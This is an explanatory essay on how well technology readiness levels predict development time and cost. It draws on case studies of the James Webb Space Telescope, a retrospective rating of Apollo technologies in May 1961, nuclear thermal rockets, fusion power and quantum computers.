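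Suppose 100 technologies are at level 4. Their sponsors abandon 60, and the other 40 reach level 9 after an average of eight years. A researcher who interviews only the developers of those 40 will report that moving from level 4 to level 9 takes eight years on average. That figure is useful to a sponsor deciding whether to continue at level 4, but the 60% chance that the technology will never reach level 9 matters more.

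The weapons data have a related problem, because GAO compared estimates for programmes that were still running. Within four years of the 2007 review, the Pentagon had cancelled several of the 62 programmes, including the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, a new presidential helicopter and Future Combat Systems, the Army's planned family of vehicles, sensors and weapons. For these programmes, the last estimate of cost growth greatly understates the failure, because the military never received the equipment.

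Programmes with mature technology also tend to be less ambitious. The 62 programmes ranged from a light utility helicopter, a slightly modified civilian model that the Army bought, to Future Combat Systems, which had 18 main components and depended on radios and networks that other troubled programmes were developing. Differences in average results between the two groups therefore reflect size, complexity and novelty as well as readiness. If the Army had spent five more years maturing the technology for Future Combat Systems, the programme would probably have gone better, but it would still have been much harder than buying a helicopter.

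Past durations are difficult to interpret even when a technology succeeds. Reeves, Kayat and Lim, in *Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, list three things a forecaster should know about each case:

- whether the work had enough money, ran as a crash programme or survived on a minimal budget
- whether a particular vehicle needed the technology or researchers developed it in the hope of finding a use
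- whether the technology made the vehicle possible or only improved it

A technology that took twenty years on a tiny budget might have taken five with proper funding. The records include the years between levels but not the funding, so two technologies with the same timeline may have needed very different amounts of work.

All these samples also consist of funded projects with a fairly definite product. Delay and cost growth can only be measured against an initial schedule and budget. Forecasters of unprecedented projects have to look for substitutes. For a base on the Moon, Reeves and colleagues suggest Arctic and undersea research stations, which share some of the difficulties but not the low gravity or the lack of air. For a goal that nobody knows how to achieve, the choice of substitute may affect the forecast more than any readiness level does.

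A better study would record levels when assessors assign them, follow every project including the cancelled ones, and note how difficult the remaining work seemed at the time. Researchers could then check whether projects of similar difficulty did better when they started at a higher level. El-Khoury and Kenley also call for models that combine TRLs with other measures, but they had too little data to build one.

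### The James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope launched more than seven years late, although NASA had taken unusual care to mature its technology early. The telescope observes infrared light from about 1.5 million kilometres away, where no astronaut can repair it. Its 6.5-metre-wide mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court had to fold up inside a rocket and open in space. In January 2007, reviewers judged that its ten critical technologies had reached level 6. NASA's standard required this by the preliminary design review, which was more than a year away.

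NASA committed itself to a date and a budget in 2008 and had to revise both repeatedly.

| Plan | Launch date | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | June 2014 | $4.96 billion |
| 2011 | October 2018 | $8.84 billion |
| 2018 | March 2021 | $9.66 billion |

The James Webb Space Telescope launched on 25 December 2021, seven and a half years after the date in the 2008 plan. By the 2018 plan, its cost had grown by 95 per cent.

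Most of the delay had little to do with whether the ten technologies could work. In 2010, an independent panel blamed budgeting and management, not technical performance. The 2008 budget had left too little money in reserve, and managers had repeatedly postponed work to stay within each year's funding, which raised its cost. The 2011 plan corrected many of these problems but added more than four years to the schedule.

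The next long delay came during assembly and testing. Folding and unfolding the sunshield took much longer than planned, and its thin sheets tore. Technicians cleaned thruster valves with the wrong solvent, and screws and washers came loose from the sunshield's covers in a test that simulated the noise of launch. In 2018, another independent board named human error, excessive optimism and the system's complexity among the causes. The pandemic then contributed to the final postponement.

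One of the ten technologies, the cooler for the mid-infrared instrument, did contribute to the trouble. It arrived more than a year late, even though it had been at level 6 since 2007. Its makers had shown that the design could work, but still had to build a flight unit that met every requirement.

The curve of Dubos and colleagues would have predicted only part of Webb's delay. When NASA committed to the project in July 2008, it planned to launch in 71 months. It took 161, a slippage of 127 per cent. For a programme that starts at level 6, the curve gives an average slippage of 29 per cent and a worst case of 67 per cent. If slippage were normally distributed, as they assume, Webb's would be almost six standard deviations above the average, which should practically never happen. Very long delays are evidently more common than a normal distribution implies.

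The comparison is rough, because Dubos and colleagues averaged all of a programme's components, while Webb's rating covered only its critical technologies. It also depends on the starting date. The slippage would be about 64 per cent, just within the worst case for level 6, if it were counted from 2002, when NASA chose the main contractor. But the technologies had not reached level 6 by then.

The sunshield is the clearest example of a correct rating that left out much of the work. Its thin, heat-resistant sheet was one of the ten critical technologies, and the material worked in space. The tears and loose screws appeared when technicians joined five full-size layers to a spacecraft, folded them, shook them and opened them again, which nobody had done by 2007.

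## What the scale would have said about the Moon landing in May 1961

Apollo started from a much lower level than the James Webb Space Telescope, yet it met its deadline. On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to support landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. NASA then had just 15 minutes of experience with people in space. Two astronauts landed on 20 July 1969, eight years and two months after the speech.

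The scale did not exist in 1961, so we assigned the ratings below by applying the nine-level definitions to what engineers had demonstrated by the day of the speech. Much of the evidence comes from NASA's *Project Apollo*, a collection of planning documents from the time. The last column gives dates that no assessor could have known in May 1961.

| Technology | Evidence by 25 May 1961 | Level | First demonstration in space |
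|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 engine for the first stage | A prototype combustion chamber had reached full thrust in a very brief ground test | 4 | November 1967 |
| Hydrogen-fuelled upper stages | Small engines had run on test stands; a much larger one was in early development | 3–4 | November 1963 (small engine), February 1966 (large engine) |
| Onboard guidance | Missiles could steer themselves for a few minutes; NASA had not yet hired anyone to build a lunar system | 3 | August 1966 |
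| Heat shield for return at lunar speed | Calculations and early laboratory results | 3 | November 1967 |
| Rendezvous and docking | Calculations and simulator studies | 2–3 | December 1965 (rendezvous), March 1966 (docking) |
| Crewed lander | Several competing concepts | 2, or no rating | January 1968, without a crew |
| Life support for a week or more | One American had spent 15 minutes in flight | 3–4 | August 1965 |
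| Knowledge of the lunar surface | Observations from a distance | No rating | February 1966, by a Soviet probe |

### Where assessors could disagree

The F-1 had the strongest evidence. NASA had ordered the engine in January 1959, and it was meant to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust, about 19 times as much as the rocket that carried Alan Shepard, the first American in space, on 5 May. Shortly before the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, a prototype chamber reached 1.64 million pounds, though the test was very brief, according to HistoryNet. A combustion chamber is only one part of an engine, which suggests level 4. A generous assessor might argue for level 5, because a first-stage engine starts firing on the ground and a test stand reproduces much of its environment.

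A strict assessor would point to the engine's *combustion instability*, violent pressure swings in the burning fuel. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* reports that it appeared seven times in the first year of testing, in about 10 per cent of the runs, even at less than 1 million pounds of thrust. It could burn through the chamber in milliseconds. Nobody could yet predict it reliably, and according to NASA, the first long test at full thrust came only in 1962.

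Liquid hydrogen gives a rocket more push per kilogram of fuel than kerosene does, but engineers have to keep it at about −253°C. Two hydrogen engines mattered for the Moon landing. The small one, for which NASA wanted 17,500 pounds of thrust, had run on test stands, but in March 1961 problems with its improved version led engineers to consider going back to the earlier one, according to NASA's chronology of the Saturn rockets. The large one, the J-2, was to produce more than eleven times as much thrust, and NASA had chosen its maker only a year before. An assessor could reasonably put the small engine at level 4 and the J-2 at level 3.

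Heat shields had already protected missile warheads and test capsules. But a spacecraft returning from the Moon enters the atmosphere with twice the energy of one returning from Earth orbit, and at that speed the glowing gas around it also radiates a significant amount of heat. In February 1961, a NASA committee led by George Low, the agency's head of crewed spaceflight, reported that calculations and early experiments had produced only rough estimates of this heat. The first flight tests, planned for early 1962, would reach about 9 kilometres a second, compared with about 11 for a capsule returning from the Moon.

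Rendezvous would have rated level 3 if the assessor counted simulator work as an experiment, or level 2 if the assessor required hardware. Engineers at several NASA centres had analysed launch timing and how to guide one spacecraft to another, partly with simulators.

Soviet flights provided evidence for only part of life support. Gagarin had spent 108 minutes in flight, and the Soviets had kept animals weightless for days. This was useful evidence about whether a living body can tolerate weightlessness, regardless of who built the capsule, but it did not show that an American air supply would work. Low's committee considered the animal data available in the United States too thin for firm conclusions, and when it reported, the longest that any person had been weightless was one minute.

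The last entry, the firmness of the lunar surface, isn't a technology, so it has no level. But engineers could not finish the landing gear without knowing how firm the ground was, and the Soviet probe that struck the Moon in 1959 had sent nothing back from the surface. An assessor could have rated the landing gear instead, but only if someone had decided what it had to support.

### A lander without a design

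NASA had not decided how to land. On the day of Kennedy's speech, Robert Seamans, the agency's associate administrator, asked a group led by the engineer Bruce Lundin to compare possible methods. The main candidates, with the planned rockets that each required, were these:

| Method | Launches for one landing | Where spacecraft meet | What lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | One Nova, a very large rocket | Nowhere | The whole spacecraft |
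| Earth-orbit rendezvous | Two or three Saturn C-3s, or five to seven smaller C-2s | In Earth orbit | The whole spacecraft |
| Lunar-orbit rendezvous | One Saturn C-3 | In lunar orbit | A small separate craft |
| Lunar-surface rendezvous | At least six Saturn C-2s | On the Moon | A return craft, its rocket motors and an astronaut, all separately |

In lunar-surface rendezvous, machines on the Moon would have fitted the motors to the return craft before anyone left Earth. An astronaut would then have landed nearby in a second capsule, walked to the return craft and flown it home.

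Each method produces a different list of critical technologies. Direct flight requires the Nova rocket but not rendezvous. Lunar-orbit rendezvous needs a smaller rocket, but the crew can get home only if two spacecraft meet in lunar orbit. Every method needed hydrogen engines, guidance, a heat shield and life support, and every method that used a rocket larger than the C-2 also needed the F-1. NASA could therefore work on these technologies, and an assessor could have rated them, before anyone chose a method.

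An assessor who rated the lander in May 1961, however, might have rated a vehicle that NASA never built. Another NASA group began work on direct flight in early May and reported on 16 June in Fleming (1961), *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme's spacecraft, the group wanted a landing stage of 43,000 kilograms, 85 per cent of it fuel. The lander that carried the Apollo 11 crew to the surface weighed about 15,000 kilograms, including fuel.

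Even supporters of direct flight disagreed about how to land. *Contending Modes* describes how William Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wanted to aim straight at the Moon and fire the landing rockets on arrival, without going into orbit first. Maxime Faget, a spacecraft designer at NASA, objected that the crew would have no second chance if the rockets failed to light.

Few people at the time expected NASA to use lunar-orbit rendezvous, the method it eventually chose. The six members of Lundin's committee ranked six ways of using rendezvous, with 1 for the best, and added up their ranks. Earth-orbit rendezvous with C-3 rockets won with 8 points. Lunar-orbit rendezvous came third with 21, and no member put it first. On 28 July, NASA approved a purchasing plan in which the crew's entire spacecraft would land on the Moon. At the end of October, engineers at its Langley Research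 Center, including John Houbolt, were still arguing for lunar-orbit rendezvous in a report for NASA (1961).

NASA announced in July 1962 that it had chosen their method. *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that a panel of the President's science advisers remained uneasy, and that one expert examined NASA's planning closely while the agency could still reverse the decision. For fourteen months after the speech, the United States had a goal and a deadline but no settled design to rate.

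### The weakest link

Apollo is best rated at level 2 under the weakest-link rule, because engineers had formulated several lander concepts but proved none of them. If assessors left the lander unrated because it had no design, Apollo's level would depend on rendezvous and could be 3, but the project could then get a higher rating for knowing less about one of its parts.

A manager who took this level as a measure of distance would have expected a very long wait. The curve of Dubos and colleagues, extended to level 2, gives an average slippage of 271 per cent. NASA was aiming for 1967, and that slippage would have delayed a landing planned for the end of that year until 1985. The landing actually slipped by 23 per cent. The comparison is unfair to Dubos and colleagues, whose data began at level 4, but it shows how badly a forecast based on the level alone would have failed.

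The levels of the separate parts were little better at predicting which would fly first. The lander, rated lowest, was the last to reach space. But the F-1 engine, rated highest, first flew on Apollo 4 on 9 November 1967, almost two years after astronauts had achieved a rendezvous. This was partly because a technology's first flight also depends on the vehicle around it. The Gemini programme could practise rendezvous with modified military rockets, while the F-1 had to wait for the rest of the Saturn V.

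No technology in the table had reached level 6, which NASA now wants by the preliminary design review. That alone would not have ruled out Apollo under NASA's present rules, because Kennedy committed the country to a goal rather than a design, and the reviews of each spacecraft came later. NASA had to mature the technology as part of the programme.

### Why the landing took only eight years

At the median pace in the aeronautical records of Peisen and colleagues, a single technology would take seven to ten years to advance seven steps, so eight years is not unusually fast. Apollo was unusual because all its technologies were ready in time. If each of the seven technologies in the table had an even chance of being ready within eight years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be ready is 1 in 128, so NASA must have had either better odds than that or a great deal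 of luck.

One advantage was that engineers already knew the physics of the journey. Low's committee wrote that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for safe flight to the Moon. They could calculate the size of each rocket stage from the *rocket equation*:

mass before firing ÷ mass after firing = e^(Δv ÷ vₑ)

Here Δv is the change in speed the spacecraft needs and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. Lundin's group put Δv for leaving the Moon and returning to Earth at about 3.03 kilometres a second, and a hydrogen engine's exhaust leaves at about 4.12. The ratio of starting mass to final mass is therefore about 2.1. A craft of 13,100 kilograms at take-off from the Moon would have about 6,300 left afterwards, enough for its empty tanks and the 5,700-kilogram spacecraft the group wanted to bring home.

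The group worked backwards through each stage of the trip and found that such a mission needed about 95,000 kilograms in Earth orbit if the whole spacecraft landed on the Moon. That was about fifteen times what the Soviet Union's most powerful rocket had put into orbit. Engineers could state the gap in kilograms and knew that larger engines would close it. Lunar-orbit rendezvous might halve the weight they had to send towards the Moon, because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home could stay in lunar orbit.

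The goal was also exact. NASA had to land one crew and bring it back before 1970. The crew didn't have to stay long, the rocket didn't have to be reusable, and the trip didn't have to be affordable. Low's plan covered only the first landing and left further exploration for later. Unlike the requirements for the Army's WIN-T network, the goal did not change after Kennedy set it. The fixed goal let NASA change nearly everything else, including the landing method.

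More money also shortened the expected schedule. In April 1961, Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets to the Moon and what it would cost. NASA replied that plans made under President Eisenhower would lead to a landing between 1970 and 1975, as part of a space programme costing $22.3 billion over ten years. With $33.7 billion, it could attempt a landing in 1967. The technologies and their levels were the same in both plans, but the expected dates differed by at least three years.

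Much of that money paid for alternatives. Low's committee wanted to develop both orbital assembly and the Nova rocket, then slow down whichever looked less promising. In its reply to Kennedy, NASA called for large solid-fuel and liquid-fuel rockets in parallel. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn rockets, proposed a booster that would be useful whether NASA assembled its spacecraft in orbit or launched them directly. NASA never built Nova, and Apollo used no large solid-fuel boosters. But parallel work doesn't explain every success, since NASA had no second engine ready to replace the F-1.

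The eight years also leave out work NASA had already done. Logsdon argues in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* that Kennedy approved plans that rested on existing knowledge, and he rejects the idea that officials invented the landing in one weekend in May 1961. Von Braun's team began the studies that led to Saturn in 1957, and a NASA committee adopted a landing as its long-range goal in June 1959. The landing came ten and a half years after the F-1 contract.

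### How much of this is hindsight

These reasons may seem convincing only because Apollo succeeded. Anyone who knows the F-1 worked can easily conclude that its problems were solvable. Forecasts made before the landing offer a check on this. Besides the official estimates, there was a Langley plan for lunar-orbit rendezvous, which *Plush Bug, Economy Bug, Shoestring Bug* (2017) describes.

| Forecast | Expected first landing |
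|---|---|
| Plans under Eisenhower | 1970–75 |
| Low's committee, February 1961 | 1968–71 |
| NASA's reply to Kennedy, 22 April 1961 | 1967 at the earliest |
| Von Braun, 29 April 1961 | 1967 or 1968 |
| Fleming's group, June 1961 | 1967 |
| Langley's plan | March to June 1966 |

The landing in July 1969 fell within the range Low's committee had given and came within about three and a half years of every forecast made for a faster programme. The forecasters knew that nobody had docked two spacecraft or built a lander, but still expected success within about a decade. They also gave some of the same reasons that historians could give now, so those reasons are not a product of hindsight.

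But they may also have been optimistic because most of them worked for the agency that would receive the money. The Space Science Board, a group of outside scientists who advised the government, was more cautious. It strongly favoured sending people to the Moon, but on 31 March 1961 it told NASA that nobody could yet decide whether people could go on the early expeditions.

The forecasts were much less accurate about intermediate steps and cost than about the final date. In April 1961, NASA planned to soft-land instruments on the Moon in August 1963, but it first succeeded in June 1966. Low's committee expected the landing programme to cost about $7 billion, but Apollo cost about $25 billion. Perhaps the forecasts of the final date held up partly because NASA could spend more money to fix mistakes, which few later programmes have been able to do.

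Several unknowns also turned out well. Low's committee named weightlessness and radiation as the two most serious questions for the spacecraft's design. If people had been unable to tolerate a week without gravity, the spacecraft would have needed artificial gravity, which would have meant major changes to its shape and weight. The Moon's surface might have been too soft, and the F-1's combustion might have stayed unstable. If each of these four questions had an 80 per cent chance of an acceptable answer, the chance of four acceptable answers was only 41 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows how a project can look safe afterwards even if it was more likely to fail than succeed at the start.

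NASA never fully solved the radiation problem. In August 1972, between the last two Apollo missions, the Sun produced a storm of particles that could have made a crew on the Moon seriously ill. The worst accident came from a technology that an assessor in 1961 would not have marked as immature. In January 1967, three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test, and NASA flew no crew for more than twenty months afterward. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, as it had in its earlier spacecraft without such an accident.

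Hindsight can also exaggerate the difficulty. The National Academies' *Engineering and the Advancement of Human Welfare* ranks Apollo with the Egyptian pyramids and the Panama Canal, which makes it sound far harder than Low's committee did. The committee was largely right about the rockets, because engineers could calculate what they needed and work towards it through testing. It had much less reason to be confident about the human body and the lunar surface, and said so. The difficulty rating that NASA now adds to a readiness level would have let the committee record that difference, but no one in 1961 had the data to put a reliable probability on either kind of problem.

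## Readiness ratings of nuclear rockets, fusion power and quantum computers

Apollo began at level 2 and reached the Moon in eight years. By 1972, American engineers had brought a nuclear rocket engine to about level 6, yet nobody has flown one. Fusion power and useful quantum computers have not arrived either, but in those fields researchers still have hard technical problems to solve. Readiness levels reflect only some of these obstacles.

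### Nuclear rockets

A *nuclear thermal rocket* pumps hydrogen through a reactor, which heats the gas to more than 2,200°C without burning it, and expels it through a nozzle. The engine gets about twice as much push from each kilogram of propellant as a chemical rocket. This could roughly halve the journey time to Mars, according to Palomares, Werner and colleagues (2022) in *Considerations for Nuclear Thermal Propulsion Reactor Technology Readiness Level Advancement*.

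The United States began work on a nuclear rocket engine in 1955 under Project Rover, which grew to include NERVA, a programme to turn the reactor into a complete engine. *Subscale Maturation of Advanced Reactor Technologies (SMART)* (Searight, Palomares and colleagues, 2022) reviews the results. Engineers ran reactors on the ground at up to about 4,000 megawatts, comparable to the heat output of a large power station's reactor. XE-Prime, a complete engine on a test stand, produced 55,000 pounds of thrust. In 1972, the Nuclear Furnace, a small reactor for testing fuel, ran at full power for 109 minutes.

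Before these successes, the flow of propellant caused vibrations that damaged the structure of early reactors such as Kiwi B4A, according to the National Academies' *Space Nuclear Propulsion for Human Mars Exploration* (2021).

Searight and colleagues assigned technology readiness levels in hindsight to Rover/NERVA and four other American programmes, based on what each had achieved by the time it ended. Costs are in 2021 dollars.

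| Programme | Years | Cost | Reactor | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover/NERVA | 1955–73 | $8.8 billion | 6 | 6 |
| Pluto, for a nuclear-powered cruise missile | 1957–64 | $2.3 billion | 6 | 6 |
| General Electric 710 | 1962–68 | $117 million | 4 | 5 |
| Argonne nuclear rocket | 1963–66 | Unknown | 3 | 5 |
| Space Nuclear Thermal Propulsion | 1987–94 | $373 million | 3 | 5 |

A new programme doesn't necessarily advance a field. The last programme finished three readiness levels below a reactor that engineers had tested more than twenty years earlier. It used a different design, with fuel in small coated particles that failed in a test at the intended temperature.

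NERVA ended in 1973 because the government stopped funding it. Its engineers had not yet shown that the fuel could survive many restarts at full power without corroding, so a flight might still have exposed serious problems. But the tests had already shown that such an engine could work. In the following decades, the lack of money and of a mission held nuclear rockets back more than any known technical barrier did.

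The delay also created new technical work. Palomares and colleagues give three reasons why engineers cannot simply rebuild the old reactor. First, some of the materials and manufacturing methods no longer exist, so nobody can reproduce the exact alloys and their impurities. Second, NERVA used weapons-grade uranium, with about 93 per cent of the isotope that sustains the reaction. American policy is now to keep that share below 20 per cent where feasible, which changes the reactor's design and the conditions inside it. Third, NASA now wants more from the engine, as a Mars mission could require up to four hours of firing in total, more than twice what the Nuclear Furnace achieved.

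Searight and colleagues therefore warn that a modern design may have a lower level than NERVA did. NERVA's technology became less ready because its suppliers disappeared and its requirements changed, whereas the cryptographic function SHA-1 became obsolete because attackers improved. In both cases, an old test report would overstate what a project could rely on today. Existing facilities also cannot reproduce the engine's heat, radiation and flowing hydrogen all at once. Searight and colleagues propose a small-scale test facility, which engineers might build by modifying an existing nuclear one. They want a new ground test site for larger reactors developed at the same time, so that it is ready when a full engine needs testing.

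The latest attempt to fly a nuclear engine, the DRACO project, ended in 2025. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, started the project in 2020 with $10 million and aimed to demonstrate an engine in space in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NASA joined in 2023 and took responsibility for the engine while DARPA handled the spacecraft, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025). After choosing a main contractor in 2023, NASA expected a flight as soon as 2027.

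DARPA then cancelled the project for economic reasons. NASA's proposed budget for 2026 ended the agency's own nuclear propulsion work to save money, and because other ways of reaching Mars were closer to ready, according to *Some parts of Trump’s proposed budget for NASA are literally draconian*. The project had lost funding before, but this time the engine was also judged to be no longer worth its price, and an engine's readiness level doesn't measure whether there are cheaper alternatives.

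Some work on nuclear rockets continued. Between July and September 2025, NASA's engineers ran more than 100 tests of propellant flow through a full-scale model of a reactor, without any nuclear reaction. Nuclear Engineering International's *NASA tests nuclear space tech* describes them as the first such tests of a full-scale prototype since the 1960s. The design resisted destructive vibration, which had damaged the early Rover reactors. The engineers were partly recovering knowledge that their predecessors had gained sixty years earlier.

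### Fusion power in twelve issues

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Most power plant designs use two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, and heat them to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature they form a *plasma*, a gas whose nuclei and electrons have separated. A *tokamak*, the most common type of fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring.

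The ordinary TRL definitions are little help in rating a fusion power plant, because they do not specify what counts as a relevant environment for a plasma or a reactor wall. Mark Tillack and the ARIES team, an American group that produced conceptual designs for such plants, wrote a version that does. Tillack (2008) presented the method in *An evaluation of fusion energy R&D gaps using Technology Readiness Levels*, and a journal paper followed (Tillack 2009).

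The team started with criteria that a committee of electricity companies, the potential customers for fusion plants, had listed in 1994: competitive cost, safety good enough for public acceptance, and reliable operation. The team used these criteria to derive twelve issues that any design would have to resolve.

| Customer's requirement | Issues |
|---|---|
| Economic power | Distributing the plasma's power; handling its heat and particles; running hot enough to generate electricity efficiently; manufacturing the reactor core; making the core last |
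| Safety and environment | Containing tritium; controlling materials that become radioactive; managing waste |
| Reliable operation | Controlling the plasma; controlling the whole plant; managing the fuel cycle; maintenance |

The team then defined the nine levels separately for each issue, described a specific power plant as the goal, and rated the state of research against it. The levels for the components that face the plasma and absorb its heat and particles are as follows.

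| Level | What researchers must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Worked out how much heat and how many particles the components must withstand |
| 2 | Explored concepts for armour and cooling |
| 3 | Tested small samples and modelled the results |
| 4 | Tested part of a module for a long time under realistic heat or particle flows |
| 5 | Tested a module under both at once |
| 6 | Tested a complete subsystem under both at once |
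| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in a fusion machine |
| 8 | Qualified the actual system in a fusion machine over long periods |
| 9 | Run the actual system to the end of its life in a power plant |

Tillack also listed the facilities that each level would require, from small electron-beam rigs at level 3 to a demonstration power plant at level 9. This list makes the tailored scale more useful to a planner than the general one, because it shows that moving these components from level 6 to level 7 requires a fusion machine, not just more laboratory time.

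The American Nuclear Society's *Fusion Energy Division December 2008 Newsletter* reported that most fusion power issues were at levels 1 to 3. Even controlling the plasma and managing its power had reached only level 3 or 4, after half a century of work by physicists. Maintenance was the least advanced. A commercial plant would need very fast, highly automated repairs because it earns nothing while shut down.

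The team's own experts assigned these ratings, so another group might have placed some issues a level higher or lower. The ratings also depended on the plant design. Low-temperature, water-cooled components were further along than the hot, gas-cooled ones the team chose, but they are less suited to an efficient power plant. A project could raise its ratings by choosing the older technology, but it might then produce electricity that nobody would buy.

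The team also considered ITER, a very large tokamak that an international partnership is building in France. If ITER met all its goals, the team expected it to bring the plasma and safety issues to level 6. It would add little to several others, because it uses many technologies that a power plant could not and has no equipment for generating electricity. Rating each issue separately shows such gaps, which would be easy to overlook if one asked only whether ITER had succeeded.

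A successful fusion experiment can still be far from a power plant. In December 2022, an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California became the first to release more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel capsule, producing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. But GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2023) notes that powering the lasers took about 300 megajoules, so the fusion energy was only about 1 per cent of that. The experiment settled an important question of physics but made no progress on most of the twelve issues.

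### Dates for fusion

GAO's 2023 assessment also collected projections of when fusion would supply electricity. The last row of the table adds the target from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026).

| Source | Projection |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy's advisory committee, 2020 | Economically viable fusion by the mid-2040s |
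| National Academies, 2021 | A pilot plant between 2035 and 2040 |
| White House and Department of Energy, 2022 | A pilot-scale plant on the grid by the early 2030s |
| Several governments | Demonstration plants around 2050 |
| Many fusion companies | Commercial viability between 2031 and 2035 |
| Department of Energy, June 2026 | Pilot plants and commercial power in the mid-2030s |

The dates differ partly because a pilot plant is easier to build than a competitive one. But even dates for similar goals differ by a decade or more, although everyone could see the same experiments. GAO listed the unsolved problems and did not derive any of the dates from readiness levels. One problem is finding materials that can withstand decades of neutron bombardment, which no existing facility can fully test. GAO judged that some of the problems could take at least ten years to solve.

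GAO's *Fusion Energy* (January 2025) reported that key technologies were still at low readiness levels, although the government had funded fusion research since 1951. For example, nobody has demonstrated a large-scale *breeding blanket*, a layer around the plasma that would make new tritium fuel. Power plants would need one because the world's tritium supply is far too small for a fleet of them. The Department of Energy also had a second scale for how ready the market is to adopt a technology, covering 17 kinds of risk such as supply chains and public opinion. The department's 2024 fusion strategy identified such risks but gave no score, and no timetable for dealing with them.

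The department published a roadmap in October 2025 and a final version in June 2026. Dalton (2025) reported in *US Sets Out Roadmap To Fusion By Mid-2030s* that the first version combined the department's goal of commercial fusion by the mid-2030s with a warning about "critical gaps" in science, materials and technology. The department presents the date as the aim of a national strategy, so it is better read as a target that money and effort might achieve than as a forecast based on the technology's present state.

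Earlier target dates for fusion have slipped. Laila El-Guebaly, a fusion engineer, recalled in the 2008 newsletter that researchers in the early 1970s had hoped for a power plant within 50 years, and that many countries still expected to wait another 50. ITER's first plasma was then expected in 2018, ten years away. By January 2025, operations were expected to start in 2034, nine years away. Fusion research had advanced a good deal in the meantime, but its largest project was hardly any closer to starting.

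Rating the parts is still worthwhile, and the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has published guidance on using TRLs in fusion programmes. *Fusion Specific Technology Readiness Levels*, a conference presentation, argues for internationally agreed definitions. It adds that a technology at a low level "need not be a risky choice", because a newer technology, with better tools for design and manufacturing, may move up the levels faster than an older one. This is plausible, but the presentation's curves only illustrate the idea.

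### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For certain problems, such as simulating molecules, it should need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. But heat, stray fields and imperfect controls easily disturb qubits. Most designs for a useful machine therefore rely on *error correction*, which combines many physical qubits into a single, more reliable one.

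Kristel Michielsen, a physicist at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, adapted NASA's scale to quantum computers as *quantum technology readiness levels*. The first two levels cover theory and basic research. Level 3 requires imperfect physical qubits, and level 4 a system of several qubits with the equipment to control them. At level 5, engineers have built a small processor without error correction, and level 6 adds error correction. A level 7 prototype solves small problems that matter to users. Level 8 requires a scalable machine that has passed its tests, and level 9 a machine that outperforms ordinary computers.

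These definitions help because the general scale's terms, such as "breadboard" and "relevant environment", have no obvious meaning for a qubit. They also make error correction a separate step, so a company cannot claim a high level just because it has a working chip. The difficulty is that the scale covers all the growth after level 6 in two or three steps. A small processor with error correction might have a hundred qubits, while a useful machine might need hundreds of thousands, along with the wiring, cooling and control electronics to run them.

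For quantum computers, level 9 also depends on how well ordinary computers perform. If programmers found a much faster method for ordinary computers, a quantum computer could lose its lead without any change to its hardware. NASA's level 9, by contrast, requires only that a system has done its job on a mission.

Researchers from several American and European universities compared six types of quantum hardware in *Science*, using the standard nine readiness levels. They found measurable progress in each type but concluded that important applications would need much larger machines with far fewer errors, according to The Quantum Insider's *When Will Quantum Technologies Become Part of Everyday Life?*. The main obstacles included materials, manufacturing, wiring and power.

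Quantum Zeitgeist's *When will quantum technologies become part of everyday life?* reports using large language models to estimate the levels. This is a quick way to summarise published opinion about a field, but it does not replace a readiness assessment. The levels are probably best read as a rough ranking.

### DARPA's review of whole designs

DARPA took a different approach with its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, announced in 2024, which evaluates whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than the machine costs to build and run. The test is the same for every type of hardware, and the companies do not compete with one another, so all of them could pass or none could.

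The review has three stages. In Stage A, which lasts about six months, a company describes its complete machine and argues that it could work by the deadline. In Stage B, which lasts a year, it presents a detailed research plan, including the main risks, how it will reduce them and which prototypes it will build. In Stage C, government experts and outside specialists test the hardware and check whether the company can build the machine as designed. A company can receive up to $1 million in Stage A, $15 million in Stage B and $300 million in Stage C.

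Nearly twenty companies entered Stage A in 2025. In November 2025, DARPA announced that eleven had advanced to Stage B, including IBM, Quantinuum and IonQ. Their Stage B reviews should end around late 2026. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had reached the equivalent of Stage C in early 2025 through an earlier DARPA programme. Advancing means that the reviewers found a company's plan credible enough to examine further, not that they concluded the machine will work.

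Suppose a company has excellent qubits but needs a million of them, each with its own cable into a refrigerator that has room for ten thousand cables. The qubits, cables and refrigerator could each have a fairly high readiness level, but a reviewer with the complete design would see that they don't fit together. The reviewer can also ask how long each remaining step will take, whether two steps depend on the same scarce equipment, and whether the finished machine would be too expensive to use. These questions concern the distance to the goal, and an assessor who rates the parts separately doesn't have to answer them.

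Audits also have weaknesses. Like experts who rate difficulty, DARPA's reviewers have to predict whether a company will solve unsolved problems, and they may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Companies share their designs in confidence, so outsiders learn which companies advanced but rarely why. An audit also needs a complete design, which NASA did not have for its lunar lander in May 1961. By contrast, researchers can rate the readiness of a promising component years before anyone knows what system it will be part of.

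The Department of Energy's Milestone programme for fusion comes close to this approach. Eight companies are working towards early designs and technology roadmaps for pilot plants. GAO reported in 2025 that the department pays only when a company reaches an agreed milestone, and that the companies must cover more than half the cost. But each company proposed its own milestones, so reaching them shows that it is keeping to its plan, not that the plan leads to a competitive power plant. DARPA's fixed test makes it harder for a company to choose an easier goal.

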